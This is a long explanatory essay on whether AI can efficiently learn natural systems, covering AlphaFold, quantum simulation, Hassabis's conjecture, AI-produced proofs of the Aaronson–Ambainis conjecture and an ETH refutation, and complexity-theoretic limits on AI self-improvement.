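Much of the information came from evolution. Related proteins in different species usually fold into similar shapes even though their amino acids differ. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other. When two positions change together across many species, a network can infer that they are close in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. AlphaFold 2 combined such clues with patterns from known structures and physical constraints that its designers built in. It then fed each predicted structure back through the network several times to refine it. Over about a year, DeepMind used it to predict structures for all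 200 million known proteins, more than a thousand for every structure biologists had measured.

AlphaFold's success is compatible with a mathematical result from the 1990s, which was never a good reason to expect it to fail. Computer scientists studied simplified models in which the protein chain folds on a grid, and proved that finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method that always worked would give a fast method for every problem in NP. But the proof is about the worst possible sequences, and evolution has removed many of the hard cases. If a protein's lowest-energy shape were that hard to find, the molecule itself would probably get stuck in some other shape on the way, and a cell would have little use for it. AlphaFold also doesn't need to find the lowest energy exactly, only to come close to the shapes that biologists measure.

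AlphaFold is strong evidence for the argument from selection in protein folding, but weaker evidence about the rest of nature. Its developers benefited because evolution favored sequences that fold reliably and left millions of related sequences to compare. Researchers studying magnets or stars have no evolutionary relatives to compare.

### Where protein prediction is still weak

AlphaFold 2's developers reported in 2021 that its accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein. In the same year they ran it on nearly all human proteins and got confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids. Many of the others lie in disordered regions, which are stretches of the chain that don't settle into one shape. A single structure can't describe these regions correctly, so biologists need to know which shapes the chain takes and how often it takes each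 one. The archive of measured structures contains little information about that.

Even a well-folded protein moves, and Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a static snapshot. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, other proteins and small molecules. Hassabis says it handles these interactions in pairs, whereas a cell has cascades of interactions among many molecules. Humans have about 20,000 genes for proteins, which allows about 200 million pairs of proteins but about 1.3 trillion groups of three. Hassabis hopes to progress from pairs to a pathway (a sequence of linked reactions), then a simple cell such as yeast, and eventually a whole organism.

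Cells may still have enough learnable structure despite these limits. Most of the 1.3 trillion groups probably never act together, so a much shorter description may exist. But biologists have no record of whole-cell behavior comparable to their archive of protein structures, so the problem does not yet meet Hassabis's condition about data.

### Predicting quantum matter

Quantum physics is a harder test for the conjecture because the full description of a quantum system is usually too long to write down. Roberts's N atoms, for example, are each a tiny magnet that can point up or down. In classical physics, a list of N directions describes them completely, but quantum physics requires a wavefunction, which assigns a number to each of the 2ᴺ combinations of ups and downs. For 50 atoms that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, which take up 18 petabytes at standard precision. For 300 atoms it is about 10⁹⁰,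 more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists avoid this problem by leaving out whatever hardly matters. In many materials at low temperature, each atom is strongly linked only to those near it. For a chain of 100 such atoms, a standard approximation might use two million numbers instead of 10³⁰ and still give the energy to many digits. Chemists often replace the wavefunction of a molecule's electrons with their density at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. This works well for many molecules, but often badly when the electrons affect one another strongly.

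*Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, a December 2025 essay on Quantum Frontiers, a blog run by quantum researchers at Caltech, gives two examples of quantum systems that remain out of reach. One is FeMoco, a cluster of atoms in the enzyme that lets some bacteria take nitrogen from the air. Chemists do not understand how its electrons are arranged. The other is the two-dimensional Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified picture of electrons hopping around a grid. Physicists do not know whether it can conduct electricity without resistance.

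A learner with data can sometimes predict what a program working from the equations alone cannot. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved this in 2022 for some ground states, the lowest-energy states that materials settle into near absolute zero. Their result covers families of materials that differ only in a few settings, such as the strength of a magnetic field. A classical algorithm trained on measurements of the ground state at many settings can predict its properties at new ones. For a fixed accuracy, the data and computing time needed grow only polynomially. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no classical algorithm without data could offer the same guarantee.

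Their proof requires an energy gap between the ground state and the next state up across the whole range of settings. In practice, the materials must all be in the same phase, as if one were learning about water only from liquid samples. The gap can close at a transition between phases, where the guarantee no longer applies. According to Quantum Frontiers, many of the unsolved problems are near such transitions.

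The essay is nevertheless fairly optimistic about AI in physics and chemistry, because physical properties tend to change smoothly with the settings, so a model can estimate values between examples. It suggests the main obstacle may be a lack of training data, which quantum computers could supply where experiments are too slow and unreliable. An ordinary neural network could then learn from this data and make predictions without a quantum computer.

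It also argues that a single molecule cannot be a computationally hard problem, since solving it takes a fixed amount of resources. This is correct in complexity theory, which studies how the required resources grow with the size of the problem. But a fixed amount can still be more than anyone will ever have, such as the 10⁹⁰ numbers needed to write down the state of 300 atoms.

### A signal that no classical learner could predict

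Google's experiments with quantum chips may seem to refute Hassabis. In 2024, one of its chips took minutes to perform a computation that would take the best classical computers 10²⁵ years. The chip prepared a complicated quantum state and measured it, producing a list of random-looking 0s and 1s.

Quantum Frontiers argues that this is not a counterexample. A second run of the same experiment gives a list that looks unrelated to the first, and often no experiment could verify any feature of the output. If nothing could confirm or refute a prediction, there is no pattern to discover. The conjecture excluded the lottery draws for the same reason.

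A real counterexample would need a pattern. The essay imagines a family of quantum systems of every size N, where the number of adjustable settings grows polynomially with N, and asks for some physical feature with three properties:

- A quantum computer can efficiently compute the feature from the settings. This rules out features that are exponentially faint.
- At least an ideal quantum computer can verify the result. The average of many measurements qualifies, because repeating the experiment should give the same average.
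- For randomly chosen settings, the feature is typically hard for a classical computer to compute. A few contrived hard cases are not enough.

According to the essay, if a feature has all three properties, it is possible that no machine learning model could predict it with a polynomial amount of classical computing, even with training data. The claim has to be tentative because Huang and colleagues showed that examples can make up for a calculation that takes too much computing to do from scratch. A sceptic would still have to show that examples do not help with these features.

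The essay's candidate is a 2025 Google experiment on quantities called out-of-time-order correlators. In outline, the researchers apply a random sequence of operations to the chip's quantum bits, disturb one of them, and run the sequence backward. Without the disturbance, the reversed sequence would return the chip to its starting state. They then measure another quantum bit to see how far the disturbance has spread. The result is an average, so a second quantum computer could check it.

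The evidence that this is hard for classical computers is that known methods fail, but someone may find a better one. Engineers also chose the operations at random, so the experiment doesn't show that such signals occur naturally. The essay recommends looking for them first in abstract models and then in the real world.

Whether a quantum chip counts depends on what Hassabis means by "generated or found in nature". A chip is a physical object, so a broad reading would include everything it does, even running Shor's algorithm. The conjecture would then seem to imply that ordinary computers can factor large numbers efficiently, and much of today's encryption relies on the assumption that they can't. Hassabis's exception for man-made problems suggests that he means only systems that nobody engineered. Nobody has found a counterexample among those systems.

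### The structure that quantum speed-ups need

Quantum computing theorists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether quantum computers need a pattern in their input to be exponentially faster than ordinary computers. They measured speed by how many times a computer has to look at the input, a long string of 0s and 1s. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions at once. On strings with a hidden repeating pattern, as in Shor's algorithm, the quantum computer needs exponentially fewer looks. They suspected that it never has this advantage on yes-or-no questions about random strings, and showed that this would follow from a conjecture about polynomials.

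After T looks, the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the string. It is always between 0 and 1, and no term multiplies more than 2T bits together. A small example comes from PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The influence of a bit is the average squared change in f when that bit flips. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and has no effect when x₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, and that of x₃ is 0.01. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. Here v is the variance of the polynomial and d is its degree, the largest number of bits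 multiplied together in any term.

An ordinary computer could then imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, putting its value into the polynomial, and repeating this with the remaining bits until the polynomial barely varies. If the first bit it reads, x₄, is 1, then f is between 0.6 and 0.9, and a guess of 0.75 is off by at most 0.15. If every influence could be tiny, the computer might have to read far too many bits.

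Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, claims to prove that some bit always has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷. It follows that an ordinary computer needs at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ looks to estimate the quantum computer's probability of answering yes to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of strings. This bound grows polynomially with T, and doubling T multiplies it by 256. For ten quantum looks, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the bound is about 7 × 10³⁴, far more than the length of any real input.

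The theorem removes one place to look for a counterexample to Hassabis's claim, namely yes-or-no questions about random data. It doesn't show that classical learning is efficient, because it counts only looks at the data, not the calculation needed between looks to find the bit that matters most. It also doesn't cover every kind of question. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, 2026) point out that Yamakawa and Zhandry had already found a search problem on random data for which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer looks. Aaronson (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026) adds that the proof doesn't affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of quantum physics and chemistry.

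Hassabis expects nature to be learnable because it is full of structure, but large quantum speed-ups on yes-or-no questions also require structure. Some kinds of structure make a problem manageable for a classical learner, as in protein folding, while others seem to help only a quantum computer, as in factoring. Even if survival guarantees that natural systems have structure, it doesn't guarantee that they have the kind a classical learner can use.

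### Who has checked the proof

Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein claimed a proof of the same conjecture in 2019. Aaronson writes in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they later retracted it, after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw. The new proof needed careful checking both because of this history and because AI models produced its mathematics. Turturean works at Physical Superintelligence, where he ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model inside the company's research system. Physical Superintelligence says the system had a complete proof on the third day.

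The system also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The main theorem and the version in Aaronson and Ambainis's original terms both passed this check. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reported that, according to the project's documentation, two independent implementations of Lean repeated the check. The documentation also listed limits: a person still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the published conjecture, no machine had checked the paper itself, and one of the paper's theorems relied on a result by other researchers that nobody had put into Lean.

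Outside researchers also went through the argument. Within days of the announcement on 6 November 2026, Blanc and colleagues at MIT and Stanford posted an exposition with a simplified proof, which gives weaker exponents but still proves the conjecture. They used Anthropic's public models in preparing it and said that neither company had paid them.

On 10 November, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a shorter proof by another route in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They had worked on this approach for four months with ChatGPT's help but lacked one inequality. They took a special case of it from Turturean and proved that case again from scratch. Aaronson wrote on 8 November that he had not yet understood the original proof but believed it because of the Lean check and other experts' review. The paper had not been peer reviewed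 when Infobae reported on it, but a serious error in the main theorem now looks very unlikely.

### Whether Hassabis's conjecture can be tested

Hassabis has not yet stated his conjecture precisely enough for someone to prove it, as Aaronson and Ambainis did with theirs. To say that a learner works "efficiently", he would need to define a problem's size and how fast the required computation may grow with it. He would also need to specify how much data the learner gets, how accurate it has to be, and which systems count as natural. Without these details, a defender can explain away any failure by saying that there was no pattern, the system was artificial, or a better learner would have succeeded.

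DeepMind also picks problems that meet Hassabis's three conditions, so a success like AlphaFold is weak evidence about how AI will do in fields with poor data or no clear measure of success.

Some of Hassabis's other evidence is less rigorous. He is impressed that Veo 3, a DeepMind model that generates video, learned how liquids flow and how light reflects just from videos, and he suggests that most of reality may have a similarly simple underlying structure. But his standard is that a few seconds of video look right "at least at a glance", and a splash can look right even if real water would have moved differently. AlphaFold passed a much stricter test, because CASP compared its predictions with measured structures it had not been trained on.

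Researchers can test narrower versions of the conjecture. Huang and colleagues effectively proved one by specifying the materials, the accuracy and how fast the required resources could grow. A natural material would refute the general claim if it had a signal that met all three of the essay's conditions but that no classical learner could predict, even from examples. The argument for such a counterexample would almost certainly depend on unproved assumptions about computation, as the security of most modern encryption does.

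Hassabis said in 2025 that he was working with colleagues on whether to define a new class of problems that neural networks can solve and that correspond to natural systems. A good definition would let others try to prove or refute his conjecture. For now, the successes cited for it are only illustrations, and they give a forecaster little reason to expect similar progress in another field unless that field also has good data and a clear measure of success.

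## P versus NP and problems that are too costly to search

The best-known unproved assumption about what computers can feasibly solve is that P and NP differ. Some writers have used it to argue that greater intelligence must require steeply increasing resources.

### What follows if P and NP differ

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule gives a position for up to three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in that position. Checking one setting of all the switches is quick, but there are 2ⁿ possible settings.

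Many other problems can be turned into 3-SAT. For example, a planner seating 60 wedding guests at three tables can give each guest three switches, one per table. One rule per guest requires at least one of those switches to be on. For each pair who refuse to share a table, three more rules, one per table, prevent both guests' switches for that table from being on. Anyone who could solve this puzzle of 180 switches could seat the guests.

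In the 1970s computer scientists proved that every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT with only a polynomial increase in size. 3-SAT is therefore NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The seating problem is NP-hard too, because 3-SAT puzzles translate into seating problems.

If P and NP differ, no method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Most researchers suspect they differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). Particular problems can still turn out to be easier than they looked. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) describes how three computer scientists in Kanpur found a polynomial-time method in 2002 for testing whether a number is prime. But nobody had shown that testing primes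 was NP-hard, so their method did not give a fast way to solve the other problems in NP.

The practical difference between polynomial and exponential growth is how much a faster computer helps. Suppose one computer can take 10¹⁸ steps and a faster one can take a thousand times as many.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²¹ steps |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
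| 1.31ⁿ | about 153 | about 179 |
| 2ⁿ | about 60 | about 70 |

The owner can handle a problem ten times larger with the n³ method, but the same money adds only ten switches with the 2ⁿ method. A better algorithm can help far more than a bigger computer, even if its running time is still exponential. The middle row, 1.31ⁿ, is roughly the best running time that anyone had proved for 3-SAT before 2026. Moving from 2ⁿ to 1.31ⁿ raises the limit from 60 switches to 153. Reaching 153 with the 2ⁿ method would take about 10²⁸ times the compute.

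### Naam's argument about self-improvement

In 2014 the writer and technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of arithmetic to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly redesign itself into a superintelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, quotes two of his posts. Naam pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet computational chemistry is still hard, because the amount of computation needed grows much faster than the size of the molecule. He thought designing minds was probably similar. If the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

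The 70% comes from assuming that twice the ability solves a problem twice as hard, which yields an intelligence of √2 ≈ 1.41, or about 70% of 2. But this contradicts the example, in which a team with an intelligence of 1 built an AI with an intelligence of 2, so the team could handle a difficulty of 2² = 4. An AI with twice the team's ability should handle a difficulty of 8 and build a successor with an intelligence of √8 ≈ 2.83. The next generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and none gets past 4. Naam's second post includes a reader's graphs that also assume an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2. Almost every kind of non-linear difficulty in them led to convergence, not a runaway.

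This corrected version supports Naam's main claim that growth would slow down, but it is a much weaker guide to where growth would stop. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power 1.1 instead of 2, the same calculation puts the ceiling at 2,048 times the original team. The ceiling exists only because each generation starts from scratch with the same amount of time. If each AI could build on its predecessor's work, an exponent of 2 would give steady growth with no ceiling.

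Gwern restates the broader argument from complexity as a chain of premises, roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have small long-term consequences.
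6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. The arrival of intelligent AIs will therefore matter little in the long run.

He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, and calls each of the first five questionable or false.

### How well Gwern's replies work

NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. Programs that solve 3-SAT and similar puzzles with millions of rules routinely help engineers check software and prove theorems. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, is also NP-hard. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers found a tour and proved it was the shortest.

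This is strong evidence against premise 2 as a general claim, but it doesn't show that typical cases are always easy. On random 3-SAT problems with about 4.26 rules per switch, the best solvers fail at a small fraction of the size they handle in industry. Random rules have few of the regularities that solvers can use in software and road maps.

An approximate answer is often good enough when the exact one is too hard to compute. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Researchers can know this without finding the shortest tour because they can prove that no tour is shorter than a certain length.

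Some NP-hard problems are hard even to approximate. If every rule in a 3-SAT puzzle mentions three different switches, a random setting satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. Guaranteeing noticeably more than that is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies them all. For other problems, a nearly correct answer is no help. A decryption key with one wrong digit, for example, usually produces gibberish. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists as an open research question which classes of problems have good approximations.

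A method can also be faster if it only has to handle some cases. Sorting n arbitrary items by comparing them takes about n log n comparisons. A teacher sorting exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can put each in one of 101 piles, which takes about n steps. AlphaFold benefited similarly because it only had to predict the structures of proteins that evolution had kept. This reply works where the cases have something in common, but someone who doubts that the field has learnable structure would dispute that they do.

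Sometimes people can avoid a hard problem by changing it. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor. Gwern's best example is espionage, where agencies often read encrypted messages by stealing the key or bugging the computer, without breaking the encryption. Engineers have a lot of freedom to change the problem because they can usually accept any design that works. Scientists have less, since someone who wants to know how a particular enzyme works, for example, can't swap it for one that is easier to simulate.

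Gwern's reply about constant factors is weaker, because it is a good answer to Naam's square-law example but not to his exponential ones. Complexity classes don't depend on how fast each step is, and Gwern argues that better code and specialized chips could let one agent handle problems twice or ten times as large as another's. He is right about an n³ method. But with a 2ⁿ method, going from 60 switches to 120 takes about 10¹⁸ times the compute, which better chips won't provide. Adding more hardware has the same limitation.

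He also argues that a small advantage can bring a large reward, and that such rewards can compound. A company whose bid is 1% cheaper may win the entire contract, and an investor who earns one percentage point more each year has about twice as much after 70 years. This is a serious objection to premise 4 when agents compete. It matters less for discovery, because being slightly better than every rival at searching for a drug doesn't help if nobody finds one.

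### Why a shared limit need not stop machines at human level

Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers, so we can learn nothing from it about how they differ. To defeat humanity, Aaronson says, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" and have better imperfect rules of thumb than the ones people inherited from evolution. They would not have to solve every NP problem quickly.

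Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need not fear for their jobs. Gwern replies that chess and Go are computationally hard in the same way, yet computers beat the best humans at both. The programs do not play perfectly, but they play much better than people.

P ≠ NP is therefore a poor reason to expect AI progress to stall near human ability, unless human rules of thumb are already close to the best possible. Progress could still stall at some higher level.

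### When typical problems are hard

The argument from complexity is much stronger if typical cases are hard. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, none of which mathematicians have ruled out. They differ partly in whether one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, because factoring the product is much harder.

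| World | What is true there | What it means for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or close enough in practice | Finding a short rule is about as easy as checking it |
| Heuristica | Hard NP problems exist, but they almost never come up | Efficiently generated patterns are learnable |
| Pessiland | Typical NP problems can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Typical patterns are learnable, though many searches are not feasible |
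| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot set up secret communication in public | Some typical patterns are not learnable |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can set up secret communication in public | Some typical patterns are not learnable |

The learning column relies on two results. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) proved that several kinds of learning are feasible on average exactly when one-way functions do not exist. Pessiland was so named because it seemed to combine the disadvantages of all the other possible worlds, with hard problems and no secure encryption, but Hirahara and Nanashima call it a "wonderland for machine learning".

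Two years later, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) proved a stronger result for Heuristica in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*. In their setting, an unknown program produces a sequence of observations in a reasonable time, and a learner has to predict each observation from the earlier ones. If NP is easy on average, one efficient learner works for every such program, and the number of observations it needs grows only in proportion to the program's length. For a 1,000-bit program, the learner would need about a million observations, times some constant, to predict with an error of at most 0.1 in nine rounds out of ten.

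These theorems help make Hassabis's conjecture precise. Without one-way functions, something close to it would be true for patterns that an ordinary computer could generate. If one-way functions exist, a laptop can generate patterns that no efficient classical learner can discover, so the conjecture is false on its broadest reading. Most cryptographers believe that we live in Cryptomania, where one-way functions exist and secure public-key cryptography, which online banking relies on, is possible.

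Learning parity with noise is an example of a short rule that seems infeasible to learn. In one version, a panel has 1,000 switches, some of them secretly wired to a lamp. The lamp lights when an odd number of the wired switches are on, except that one time in ten, at random, it does the opposite. A learner sees random settings of the switches and whether the lamp was lit for each. The rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, one per switch, and about 2,000 observations contain enough information to identify it.

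Without the noise, the learner could treat the observations as simultaneous equations and solve them in about 1,000³, or a billion, steps. With noise, the errors multiply as the learner combines equations, and the best published methods take nearly exponential time. A guess that is wrong about the wiring of just one of the 1,000 switches also predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, so a neural network that learns by small adjustments can't detect that it is getting closer to the answer.

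Encrypted messages are similar. The algorithm for AES, the encryption method in Zhao's example, is public and fits on a few pages. A common version uses a 128-bit key, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that AES or parity with noise is hard, but many capable people have looked for shortcuts and failed.

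### How often nature poses such problems

Nobody has a good estimate of how many scientific questions resemble parity with noise. There is reason to think they are uncommon in biology. In a cell that worked like the lamp, a mutation in any wired gene would flip the outcome. Evolution could not gradually improve such a cell, because a nearly correct design would do no better than a random one. Natural selection depends on partly correct designs doing better, so it tends to produce systems in which a learner's partly correct model also does better than chance. Cryptographers, by contrast, work hard to design systems in which a partly correct guess gives no advantage, and other experts still break many of those designs.

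Physical systems not shaped by evolution offer less reassurance, but scientists often don't need to solve the hard problem. In a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnetic material, the atoms pull on each other in conflicting ways. Finding the arrangement with the lowest energy is NP-hard in standard models. A real spin glass gets stuck in some other arrangement, and that is the one experimenters measure.

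Hard learning problems may be more common where someone wants to hide a pattern, as in military communications or fraud. They could also arise when scientists try to infer a cause from its result. The evidence from biology makes it unlikely that most of nature is like ciphertext, but it doesn't show that every important field is easy to learn.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems might be solvable in far less than exponential time. For example, a method that solved 3-SAT with n variables in n^(log n) steps would not be polynomial, but it would be much faster than any known method. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that for some fixed number δ > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. If ETH is true, faster methods could reduce the constant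 in the exponent, but not below δ.

Genewein and colleagues include "candidate refutations" of ETH in a list of things that AI systems have already produced. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced one on 26 October 2026. OpenAI's preprint claims a method that counts all the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle in about

2^(C·n·log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is some constant. The exponent still grows with n, but it becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so no fixed δ works.

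Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the method with a small example. Three switches must obey two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. If the rules shared no switches, the method could count the solutions to each one separately and multiply the counts, which is much faster for large puzzles. It can't do that here because both rules use switch 2.

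The method therefore adds a number, T, that can vary from 0 to 1. It replaces switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. At T = 0, this is the original puzzle. At T = 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the count follows the straight line 5 − 2T. A program given the line's value at T = 1, which is 3, and its slope, −2, can calculate the value of 5 at T = 0 without counting the original puzzle's good settings directly.

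Large puzzles give a more complicated curve, and the method has to collect enough heights and slopes to reconstruct it. Calculating the slopes takes a lot of computation because they involve the connections that the dial was meant to cut. Most of the proof is about keeping the amount of computation below 2ⁿ. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, described in an appendix.

### Who has checked the refutation

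The evidence that ETH is false is strong, although the formal reviewers had not reported by early November. OpenAI published a computer-checked Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler follow-up proofs. He had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast".

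Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted ETH in public, are helping to organize an independent review, according to an AFP interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. On 7 November, the news site ShiftDelete.Net reported in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) that experts had not yet given their verdict.

Other researchers differ in how much they assume. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat ETH as false. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still calls the new algorithms "reported", and Dias and Lima assume the proofs are right without assessing them. A fatal error now seems unlikely, because there is a computer-checked proof and people have written simpler versions.

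### What the refutation changes

The refutation makes almost no difference to solving real puzzles. If the constant C were 1, the exponent would be about 71% of n for a million switches and still 63% for a trillion. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 3, the bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

They also worked out the constants in OpenAI's best proof for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. The proof guarantees a faster method than trying every setting only when the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. Nobody could write down a puzzle that large, so the proof doesn't guarantee any speed-up in practice, though a later one may have better constants.

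The result also leaves P versus NP open and gives no faster method for many NP problems. Translating a traveling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the saving disappears, as Computational Complexity explains. Other problems do gain a faster method in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of the independent set problem, which asks for a large group of people no two of whom know each other. The paper reports no known benefit for problems whose solution has to form a connected network, because the natural translations again use too many switches. The refutation also doesn't directly break existing encryption, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

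It matters much more to theorists. Many papers prove that, if ETH is true, no method can solve a particular problem faster than a certain limit. NDTV reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, said around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

Much of that work can survive in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It implies that no method for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent from n to a fixed lower power such as n^0.99. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by less than that, so they don't contradict the hypothesis. Where a proof based on ETH ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than √n, the older hypothesis can still rule out n^0.49.

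The refutation is a reason to be careful with claims about permanent limits on AI progress. ETH had lasted 27 years, and hundreds of studies relied on it. The best known method for a problem may use more computation than necessary, and even a widely used assumption about the best possible method may be wrong. But a limit that is wrong in theory can still hold in practice, as this one does for every puzzle that anyone will ever solve.

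### Problems that no algorithm can solve

No algorithm can solve some problems, however much compute it has. In 1936 Alan Turing proved this for the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always predict this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

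Physics has undecidable problems too. One is whether a system has a spectral gap, which is an energy gap above its ground state. Huang and colleagues needed this gap for their learning guarantee. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible set of interactions on an infinite two-dimensional grid, whether the gap exists. They designed interactions that imitate a computer running a program, so an algorithm that could always tell whether there was a gap would also solve the halting problem.

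These proofs rule out any single method that works for every case, but people can still settle particular cases and even large families of them. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which of the simplest five-state computing machines eventually stop. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of instructions for such a machine. Of the machines that stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. Six-state machines are harder, and for at least one of them the answer depends on an unsolved number puzzle.

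The spectral gap result also applies only to an infinite grid. A real material has a finite number of atoms, and a computer could in principle calculate its gap. Cubitt and his colleagues did find that a material could seem to have no gap at every size tested and then show one at some much larger size. But they had to invent extremely complicated interactions to produce this effect, and nobody has found a natural material that behaves this way.

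Even the halting problem is decidable for a computer with limited memory. If the memory holds m bits, the machine has only 2ᵐ possible states. Once it has run for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. An observer can therefore find out whether it halts by waiting, but with just 300 bits of memory that could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

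## Open problems in mathematics as a test

Undecidability rules out a single method that settles every case, but mathematicians only have to settle one statement at a time. Mathematics is probably the best field for measuring how well AI can do that. Proving a theorem requires no observations or experiments, so missing evidence cannot hold a system back. A computer can also check a finished proof if someone writes it in Lean, as Turturean did for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. If AI systems with plenty of compute stopped solving new problems in mathematics, either the remaining problems would be too hard or the systems would have some weakness.

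Success in mathematics says less about fields where, as with proteins, only a slow experiment can check an answer.

### Whether mathematics has enough structure

Some true statements have proofs, but only extremely long ones. Suppose a program could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. To find out whether a machine ever stops, one could then list every proof up to that limit and look for a proof of "this machine stops". If the machine does stop, a record of its steps is such a proof, so a list without one would show that the machine runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no program can calculate such a limit. Whatever formula someone proposes for the limit, even 2ⁿ or one that grows much faster, some provable statement of n symbols has only longer proofs.

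Other statements may have no proof or disproof. For example, mathematicians know that it takes 5, 6 or 7 colors to color every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions that the usual axioms of mathematics may not determine which number is correct.

These results don't show that many of the statements mathematicians care about are out of reach. People usually propose a conjecture because they have noticed a pattern or proved part of the conjecture, so conjectures are more likely to be within reach than statements chosen at random.

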